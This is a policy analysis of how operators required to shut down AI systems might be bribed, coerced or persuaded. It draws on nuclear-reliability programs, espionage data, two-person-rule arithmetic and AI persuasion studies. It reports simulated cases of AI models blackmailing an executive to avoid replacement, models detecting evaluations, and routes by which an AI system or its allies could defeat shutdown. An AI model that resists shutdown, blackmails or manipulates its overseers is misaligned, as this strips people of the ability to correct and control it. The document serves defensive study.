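The military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who control, handle or guard nuclear weapons. An official, often the unit's commander, certifies each person after considering a background investigation, medical records, work performance and an interview. Monitoring continues afterward, and people must report their own problems and their colleagues'. The official can suspend someone as soon as a doubt arises, and decertify them if it proves serious. Military rules also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon.

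The four cases of deadly violence among certified staff at the Bangor submarine base show the limits of the certification. According to Schouten, the base housed 1,700 nuclear weapons at the time, and he does not report that any of the four people tried to misuse one. The two-person rules may have been enough to stop them, but it is at least as likely that they never wanted to try. If so, the cases are evidence about how well the screening worked, but not about the two-person rules.

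A scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana involved far more people. In 2014, investigators looking into drug use discovered that missile launch officers had been sharing answers to proficiency tests. The Air Force suspended more than 90 officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it and not reporting it. Launch officers work in pairs, and launching a missile normally requires a second crew to agree. Nobody misused a missile, but the officers were under the same pressure to get perfect scores, and many of them cheated together. A two-person rule works much less well when the same pressure can lead both people to break the rules.

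### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose that 200 people at a site could each cause a disaster alone, and each has a 1 percent chance of being turned during some period. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one is turned is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Better vetting that halved each person's chance to 0.5 percent would only reduce that probability to about 63 percent.

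Suppose that a disaster requires two particular people to agree, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of turning malicious. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. For this pair, the risk is a hundredth of what it would be if the site trusted either person alone. Background checks are unlikely to reduce the risk as much.

This benefit shrinks quickly if the two people's risks are correlated. If each has probability *p* of turning and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the chance that both turn is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900. A correlation that would look negligible in most studies of human behavior therefore makes joint betrayal about eleven times as likely as it would be if the risks were independent. If one person has turned, the chance that the other has too is about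 11 percent instead of 1 percent.

A single persuader who can reach everyone would create this kind of correlation. The persuader might be a foreign intelligence service, a political movement, or an AI system that talks to all the staff. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it finds an approach that works, and that a working approach turns each person with probability 10 percent. Otherwise, nobody turns. Each person's overall risk is still 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But the chance that a given pair both turn is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and the correlation is about 0.09. The two people's risks are related even if they have never met, because the same argument or offer reached both of them, and if it turns one, it is more likely to turn the other.

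A third person would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 in this example, compared with 1 in a million if everyone were independent. In the extreme case, where there is a 1 percent chance of an approach that works on everybody, adding people doesn't reduce the risk.

The table applies both sets of assumptions to the whole site of 200 people. In the middle column, the site has divided them into 100 permanent pairs, and a disaster requires both members of a pair to turn. In the last column, any two people who have turned can arrange to work together.

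| How people turn | One person can act alone | Both members of a permanent pair must turn | Any two who have turned can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 87% | 1% | 60% |
| Through one persuader | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The persuader makes it less likely that anyone turns, because it fails with everybody 90 percent of the time, but when it succeeds, it turns about 20 people at once. Permanent pairs reduce the site's risk from 87 percent to 1 percent when people turn independently, but only from 10 percent to 6 percent when one persuader is responsible. The last column shows that when staff choose their own partners, the rule does little in the independent case and almost nothing against a persuader.

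Changing partners at random prevents pairs from becoming too friendly to report each other, but it also makes it more likely that two people who have turned will eventually work together. Suppose exactly two of the 200 have turned. If the site draws permanent pairs once, the chance that these two are paired is 1 in 199. If it draws new pairs for each of 250 shifts, the chance that they work together at least once is about 72 percent. Two people who had turned separately might spend that shift without finding out about each other, but a persuader who had recruited both could tell them when to act.

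Nobody has measured the correlation among nuclear staff, but it is unlikely to be zero. Colleagues share managers, grievances and friends, and the two Dresden operators planned their robbery together. Schouten summarizes a 1990 report by Hoffman and associates on 62 insider crimes in other industries. Money motivated 92 percent of the crimes in which insiders conspired with one another and 68 percent of those committed by a lone insider, plausibly because a payment is easier to share than a private grudge.

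Motives can also change for many people at once. According to a Defense Department study that Schouten cites, 74 percent of a group of American spies from the 1980s acted for money alone. Among those from 1990 to 2007, only 7 percent did, and divided loyalties were the main motive. A site that avoided pairing two people who were in debt might have been well protected in the 1980s but poorly protected afterward.

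Sites can reduce the correlation somewhat by pairing people who have different employers, supervisors and sources of information. An outside inspector, for instance, would be less exposed to pressure from the plant's managers. The two people also need separate ways to check the facts, because one forged message can fool both if they rely on the same screen.

Requiring two people to agree is dangerous when the harm comes from doing nothing. If both must approve an emergency shutdown, either can block it, and the chance that at least one has become disloyal is about 2 percent, compared with 1 percent for one person. A sensible rule would require two people for the dangerous action but let either take the safe action alone, as a reactor operator can when shutting down the reactor.

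## Could an AI system or its allies bribe, coerce or persuade an operator?

How much a two-person rule helps depends on how hard it is to bribe, coerce or persuade one operator. There is no public record of an AI system using bribery, blackmail or persuasion to get anyone at an AI facility to keep it running, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it concerns people who betrayed their employers for human recruiters.

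### What has turned human insiders

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), part of a long-running series from a Defense Department research center, describes 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. Herbig used public sources and grouped the offenders by when they began. When an offender had several motives, coders chose the main one.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
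|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, and since 1990 it has been almost as common a main motive as money. Herbig suggests that the rise may be due to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties working in sensitive jobs. But the study counts more kinds of offense than earlier studies did, including leaks and export violations, so the broader definition may explain part of the rise.

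Money has declined as a motive for spying, but less than the older Defense Department figures that Schouten cites suggest. In Herbig's data, the share of spies who acted for money alone fell from 35 percent in the 1980s to 10 percent after 1990. The Defense Department figures show a much steeper fall, but they may have counted only spies with a single motive.

Among those who began spying after 1990, 68 percent received no payment and 60 percent volunteered. The first figure makes credit checks less useful, because an unpaid spy has no payments to detect. The second suggests that an AI system with some public sympathy might not need to recruit anyone, because a sympathetic staff member could offer to help.

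Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 offenders, and all five began before 1980. It was a lesser motive for six more. It may be rare because it works badly, since a frightened person is unreliable and has a reason to go to the police. The data can't show whether this explanation is right, because they cover only offenders and so leave out anyone who reported a blackmailer instead of complying.

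Some of the offenders didn't know whom they were helping. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, passed secrets to a businessman who paid for his gambling and offered him a share in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. An operator could likewise help a person acting for an AI system without knowing that an AI was involved.

All of these people were caught, and most of them had been passing on information for months or years. A mandated operator might only have to fail at one task on one night. These cases are therefore probably a better guide to an operator's motives than to the odds of detection.

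### Technology workers who took money

In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer support agents to copy customer records. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) traced part of the scheme to a service center in Indore, India, run by the contractor TaskUs. The thieves obtained data on more than 69,000 customers, which let criminals pose as Coinbase staff and talk some customers into handing over their money. The thieves also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for catching them.

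TaskUs identified two employees who had taken data, and said the same campaign had reached other companies that served Coinbase. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, quotes a Coinbase regulatory filing that described payments to "multiple contractors or employees". In December 2025, police in India arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

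Good pay makes an operator more expensive to bribe, but the bribe would still be worth far less than what the operator controls. The workers in Indore reportedly earned $500 to $700 a month. An amended complaint in a class action against TaskUs alleges that one of them received about $200 for each photo of customer data, so three photos would have brought in about a month's pay. A bribe equal to ten years' pay would have been about $72,000, while Coinbase estimated its own costs from the breach at $180 million to $400 million. For an operator who earned $150,000 a year, ten years' pay would be $1.5 million, which is still little to a company that might lose billions if its main AI system went offline.

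A buyer without contacts can also look for insider help on criminal forums and messaging services. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes Intel 471's analysis of 85 records from such sources. In 45 of them, criminals were trying to recruit insiders, and another 12 advertised services that insiders would perform. Transportation companies came up most often, in 19 records, followed by technology companies in 17. Intel 471 sells protection against insider threats, and its sample does not measure how common they are.

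The clearest recent case at an AI company involves a hidden recorder and doesn't look much like bribery. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30, two days after somebody installed it. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. No court has yet tested the prosecutors' account.

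Alfozan had a base salary of $385,000, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. A Saudi military official allegedly bought his wife and son's tickets home, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He is also accused of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

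If the allegations are true, he was drawn mainly by a country and a career, and a check for unpaid debts would have found nothing. Prosecutors also say he used one of OpenAI's AI agents to find out which rooms the company's leaders met in, so he did not have to ask a colleague.

### Can an AI system pay people?

AI systems can already hire and pay people, at least when a company sets them up to do it. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems by having them run small businesses, gave an agent called Luna control of a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. At a café the company runs, another agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

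Software can also post jobs for people to do on a website called RentAHuman. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 tasks open to the public there on February 20, 2026. Of these, 99 came through software channels, and the median price was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar judged that some tasks involved abuse such as account fraud or impersonation. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 tasks, with one mistake.

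There was no proof that an AI system had acted alone in any of these cases, because a person can also post through a software channel. The site labeled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 records, including every one that came through software, so workers had no reliable way to know whether a person or an AI system had hired them. Very little work seems to have been done, since 35 of the 37 tasks marked complete showed no worker hired.

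Semafor gives a much larger figure of more than 11,000 job ads, but this may count workers wanted rather than tasks, since the 303 tasks alone had room for 12,049 workers. In one case, an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. Paying for a beer delivery is very different from bribing a technician, but in either case the worker might be dealing with a stranger online who pays promptly.

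Agents' own spending is harder to measure, and the headline figures are misleading. The most widely used payment system for AI agents is x402, which lets software pay for data or computing one request at a time in a digital currency tied to the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base, the network it focused on, and found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

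Most of the payments were not commerce. By number, 21 percent were fictitious, such as a wallet paying itself, and another 64 percent moved money within one linked group of wallets. Ling and colleagues could show only that at least $187,861, less than half of Alfozan's annual salary, had reached an identifiable service. The true figure could be as high as $20.3 million.

Agents are also careless with money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents with working wallets. When sellers asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 encounters. In an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an AI-run vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom was easy to manipulate, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). An insider might well cheat an AI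 system that offered a bribe.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, raises a more basic objection. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a human each time, but it doesn't make the agent independent, because whoever runs its servers can still switch them off. This is right, but at an AI facility the people who can switch off the servers are the ones an AI system would try to bribe.

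Software can find a stranger, give them instructions and send them money. Nobody has documented an AI system that raised its own funds, hid them from its developer and used them to corrupt someone. Hiding the money is probably the hardest part today, though an AI system with a wealthy human ally would not need to hide any, because the ally could pay the bribe.

### Blackmail in simulation

The best-known evidence on coercion comes from simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company, with access to everyone's messages and permission to send its own. The emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle, was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant that afternoon. In the main version, the model also had instructions to promote American interests, and Kyle's plans conflicted with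 that goal.

The table shows, for some of the models, the share of 100 runs in which the model tried to blackmail Kyle. In the last column, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
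| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

In scenarios with neither the replacement nor the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 percent to 37 percent, which is a large improvement but still a high rate of violation for a rule with no exceptions.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave, and had removed milder options by making the rest of the board unreachable and implying that honest argument had already failed. Anthropic knew of no real case, at its own company or elsewhere.

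It is also unclear whether the models believed the situation was real. In a further 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of the runs where its written reasoning called the situation real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it called it a test. Anthropic reads this as a hint that the simulations may understate the danger. But asking the question also affected the model's behavior. It called the situation real in only 21 percent of runs, so its overall blackmail rate was at most about 30 percent, even if every run without a verdict is counted as blackmail.

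Models have changed since then. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on one test built from fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score but not behavior in separate audits. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the accompanying safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting evaluations. A low rate of misbehavior in tests of such a model is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than the same rate would have been in 2025.

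All of these experiments measure whether a model makes a threat, not whether a person gives in, and Kyle was a character in a prompt. Herbig's five cases in 209 suggest that coercion seldom turns someone into a long-term traitor, though it might lead an operator to miss one shutdown.

### How far conversation changes minds

Many experiments have now tested persuasion on real people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate an assigned topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant toward its side. (Raising the odds by 81 percent turns a 50 percent chance into about 64 percent.) Without those facts, there was no statistically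 significant difference between GPT-4 and a human.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned a bonus for succeeding. In the study, 1,242 people took part in an online quiz in which a persuader argued for either a right or a wrong answer. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent with a human. The quiz is closer to the operator's situation than a debate about politics, because participants lost a little money by believing the wrong thing.

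The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

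Hackenburg and colleagues disagree with Salvi and colleagues about how much it helps to tailor arguments to the individual. Tailoring added less than one point in Hackenburg's British study, which is more convincing because its sample was larger. This is mildly reassuring for AI facilities, since it suggests that knowing an operator's background may be less useful than it sounds. But both studies used fairly shallow information about strangers, and an AI system that had worked with someone for two years would have much more.

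Conversation can also shift firmly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in it fell by about 20 percent on average and was no higher two months later. The AI's claims were mostly true, which presumably helped.

### From opinions to acts

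These participants broke no law and risked nothing by agreeing more strongly with a statement about rail policy. They also had no training, no duty and no colleagues to answer to. An operator who ignores a shutdown order could lose their career and go to prison.

Some experiments have tested whether AI can trick people into small actions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. About 54 percent of recipients clicked the link in emails that AI had written and targeted without human help. Emails written by human experts did equally well, and generic junk mail got 12 percent. This is evidence about deceit and inattention rather than deliberate betrayal.

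*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published by Google DeepMind in 2026, reports experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. A model instructed to manipulate participants could change their beliefs and behavior in tasks about policy, finance and health, though the results varied by topic. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so counting suspicious sentences in a transcript may be a poor way to judge the danger.

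Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used automated classifiers on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and estimated that roughly 1 in 6,000 showed a severe potential for leading people to act against their own values. The study measured potential and could seldom determine what users did afterward. In most of these cases, the users had asked for the guidance, and the AI system was not pursuing a plan.

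No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system can talk trained, vetted and forewarned staff into breaking a security rule. The nearest evidence is mixed:

- Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that telling 1,601 Americans that AI had written a policy message did not make it less persuasive.
- Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Staff who had received training fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who had not. They knew that such emails existed, but nobody warned them about each one.
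- In the early 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of an AI system trying to talk a volunteer "gatekeeper" into releasing it. The gatekeepers knew exactly what he wanted and had money riding on refusing. He won three games out of five, including the first two.

Of this evidence, only Yudkowsky's games involved a forewarned person guarding something, but they are also the weakest. The persuader was human, the transcripts are secret, there were only five games, and only money was at stake. Still, they show that some people don't find it easy to say no even when they know what is coming.

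Averages can also mislead here, because a persuader at an AI facility would not have to sway the average operator. Suppose an experiment gave 900 people a realistic chance to break a serious rule at an AI's request, and none of them did. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300. At that rate, and if operators' decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of 60 operators would agree is 1 − (299/300)⁶⁰, or about 18 percent. The studies so far were not designed to find the rare people who would agree.

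Most of these conversations also lasted only a few minutes, while an operator might talk to the same system every shift for years. That would give the system more chances to persuade the operator, who would also have more chances to catch it in a lie.

### Loyalty to an AI system

Some people become attached to AI systems without anyone trying to recruit them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5. Users protested under the slogan "keep 4o", and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

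Huiqian Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the first campaign and found that people were invested in the model in two main ways. Some had built their work around it. Others described it as a companion, and some wrote about its removal as a death. The posts came from people angry enough to write them, so they don't show how common the feeling was.

The campaign kept an AI model running for about six more months. It used ordinary methods, such as petitions and canceled subscriptions, which OpenAI was free to ignore. The people involved had no access to the servers. Most people who love something do not commit crimes for it, but it is reasonable to ask what a few of them might have done with access to the building.

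One insider has already broken rules for an AI system. In 2022, when models were less capable than they are now, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine, whose job included testing the chatbot LaMDA for biased language, became convinced that it was sentient. He was technically trained and saw the chatbot's faults every day, and LaMDA was not known to be trying to recruit him. He told The Washington Post that it was sentient, published conversations with it and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later fired him.

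A British criminal case is more alarming but harder to interpret. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had responded warmly when he described his plan. But he was seriously mentally ill and seems to have had the idea before he met the chatbot, so it probably encouraged him more than it persuaded him. Chail might well have failed the psychological tests that nuclear plants use, though Lemoine would probably have passed them.

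A bribed operator knows the act is wrong, wants to keep it secret, and will stop if the payments stop or someone offers more. A sincere ally like Lemoine may instead see loyalty to the AI as a duty. There is no payment to trace or outbid, and the ally may also try to win over colleagues.

But allies often want to be heard. Lemoine went to his managers and then to a newspaper, and the two trainees at Surry held a press conference. An employer can easily reassign someone who argues openly that an AI system deserves to keep running. An ally who holds the same view but chooses to hide it is more dangerous, and the public record naturally contains few such people.

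An AI system's ally might also be right that an operator should refuse a shutdown order. An operator who refuses because the shutdown would cut off a hospital, or because the executive who gave the order had no authority to do so, is doing the job well. This makes a false reason of this kind more useful to an AI system than a bribe, because an operator who believes it will think that refusing is part of the job.

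### Reasons for doubt

A skeptic can accept all of this and still think the danger is small. The documented payments are tiny, and researchers had removed the models' good options in the blackmail tests. No experiment has come close to producing a real betrayal. Human recruiters have also been turning insiders for centuries without AI.

Trying to corrupt people is also risky for the AI system. If each operator it approached had a 50 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody would report it after three approaches would be one in eight. A single credible report could lead to the shutdown the AI system was trying to prevent, and its conversations might be on record. An AI system that could plan well enough to bribe an operator might also recognize that copying itself to another site was safer.

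These are good reasons to expect few attempts soon, but weaker reasons to expect few later. There are no mandated operators yet, so an AI system has had little reason to corrupt one, and the lack of cases so far is not evidence that attempts will stay rare. The risk of being reported also depends on operators reporting attempts, and at Dresden the man who was offered a place in a robbery seems to have told no supervisor. A law that made copying harder would also make the operators a more attractive target.

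### People who would use an AI for their own ends

The skeptic's doubts are mostly about AI systems acting for themselves. They are much weaker when a person with ordinary money and motives uses an AI system as a tool.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. Today even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI workers that obeyed one person would remove that check. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who might get exclusive use of systems that plan, hack and persuade better than any human expert. Their argument assumes AI much more capable than the models of 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to try.

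Requiring human operators would restore some of the need for human cooperation, which would make the operators valuable to an AI system's allies. An executive who wanted a system to keep running after a shutdown order could bribe the operators, but might find it easier to promote the agreeable ones and tell the rest that the order was a mistake. The AI system could help by drafting the explanation and answering the operators' questions about it at any hour.

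An outsider would have fewer options but could use some of the same help. A foreign intelligence service with stolen access to a facility's AI system could learn which operators were unhappy, and its officers could then try to recruit them. Herbig found that, among recruited spies who began after 1990, foreign services recruited 60 percent and friends and family recruited the rest. An AI system might make recruitment cheaper for these services, but they wouldn't need new methods.

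Davidson and colleagues also warn that a company's leaders could build AI systems that would be secretly loyal to them and still pass safety tests. An operator might take advice from such a system every day without knowing whose interests it served. If it recommended waiting another hour before opening the breakers, the operator could not tell whether the advice came from a malfunction, a thief or the chief executive.

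## Who is vetted at AI facilities now, and who could require more?

Outside classified work, no federal rule requires an AI company to vet the people who run its data centers, so each company decides whom to check and how closely. The safeguards that companies describe publicly mostly aim to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. Guarding against an operator who is required to shut off the power but leaves it on would mean giving priority to vetting different people.

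### What companies disclose

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from staff who could not get onto the systems that process model weights. The security standard it was adopting did not cover more sophisticated insiders, who had that access or could request it. A technician who services the servers could well be in the excluded group. Readers disagreed about how the definition applied to employees of the cloud companies that house Anthropic's models, since many of them can touch the machines but very few have permission to read the weights. Nuclear plants avoid this dispute by vetting everyone who enters the protected area without an escort, whoever employs them.

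The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is more ambitious about insiders. The company plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, including worrying behavior by staff and by the AI systems themselves. The policy also recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, all developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably mean restricting everyone up to the chief executive. But it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, because its competitors might not follow them.

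Anthropic's record with contractors has been poor. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to its models without the usual blocks on biological weapons content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vendors vetted these workers, and Anthropic has admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic staff later reviewed the most suspicious conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

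These people could talk to the models but could not reach the machines, so they were not closely comparable to mandated operators. Still, the episode shows what can happen when a company leaves vetting to its suppliers. A nuclear plant that uses outside screeners still has to audit them and make the final decision itself. At the rate used for the imaginary company earlier, one in 2,000, 25 of these 50,000 contractors would have meant harm. It is probably easier to restrict what all the contractors can do than to find those 25.

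Google's security overview for cloud customers is more typical of what data center operators disclose. Google verifies new employees' education and previous jobs. Where local law permits, it may also run criminal, credit, immigration and security checks, depending on the position. A customer cannot tell from the overview whether the person who maintains the backup generators, for example, has had a credit check.

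Europe has gone a little further. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or to the systems that control such access. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also calls for companies to restrict physical access to data centers to people who need it and to inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool for complying with the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, but Meta refused. Because the background checks depend on access to weights, they might not cover an electrician who could cut the power but had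 no access to the weights or the systems that control them.

### Security levels and staff tiers

Much of the discussion about protecting AI companies uses a scale of five security levels from RAND, a research organization. Its researchers mapped 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable model weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop:

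- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the world's leading hacking organizations, which mostly belong to governments.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organizations.

RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticized Google DeepMind's 2025 plans for setting only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's for committing to no concrete security benchmark. Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that can automate AI research.

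Nobody has reached SL5, but a nonprofit task force has drafted a standard for it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires starting now on slow work such as secure buildings. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer are among the contributors the draft acknowledges, but this does not mean either company has adopted it.

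The draft sorts every job into one of five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary office access to custody of model weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the one the government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. Employees at the middle level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the top two levels must also report travel, and weight custodians face restrictions after they leave.

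An SL5 company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Nuclear plants recheck their critical group only every three years, so on paper even a receptionist at an SL5 company would be rechecked more often than a reactor operator.

The physical rules require equipment that can process or store protected information to be inside hardened "Red Zones". Only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve important operations on model weights.

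Thiergart and colleagues write that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need the government's help. A private investigator can't search intelligence files, for example. Lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a private copy mainly risks losing the job. The task force hasn't settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws such as California and Illinois.

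A bigger problem for mandated operators is that the Red Zones might well exclude equipment that holds no secrets, such as backup generators. The two-person rule would not apply outside the zones. The draft's sensitivity levels take into account access to "security-critical infrastructure", so a company could assign generator mechanics a high level, but only if it decided that generators were critical. The task force lists how to isolate shared power and cooling as an open question. The draft also includes no measures specific to misaligned AI, though a later version probably will.

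### Help from Washington

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. President Trump issued it in early June, so the deadline fell in early October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and improving data center security. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* stresses that the partnerships are voluntary.

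The memorandum does not specify what kind of vetting the agencies might help with. RAND describes three decisions that federal vetting supports: whether someone is fit for a job, whether they may hold a position of public trust, and whether they may hold a security clearance or a sensitive post. Checking names against intelligence files would take much less work than full clearance investigations, but it would find less.

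The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could conflict with a law on mandated operators, because a mandated operator is a company employee given the power to disable an AI system. For facilities that serve both the military and the public, the law would have to settle whose order the operator follows and whether an emergency shutdown can wait for approval.

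Nevo had already proposed a larger national program. Two federal agencies, responsible for cybersecurity and background investigations, would design screening for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo thinks this might need exceptions to employment law and cites the NRC as a precedent. The program would also set up clear ways for staff to report threats to the government, and people who could undermine security on their own might eventually get special protection. This last idea deserves more attention than it has had, because operators whose families are in danger need someone to call, and most vetting treats them as suspects.

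Congress has shown some interest in vetting staff at AI facilities. In 2025 the Intelligence Authorization Act's provisions on AI security led ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, to call vetting "a central line of defense", though the site would benefit if more jobs required clearances. A company might be able to comply with the *AI Kill Switch Act* without vetting the people who control its shutdown switch.

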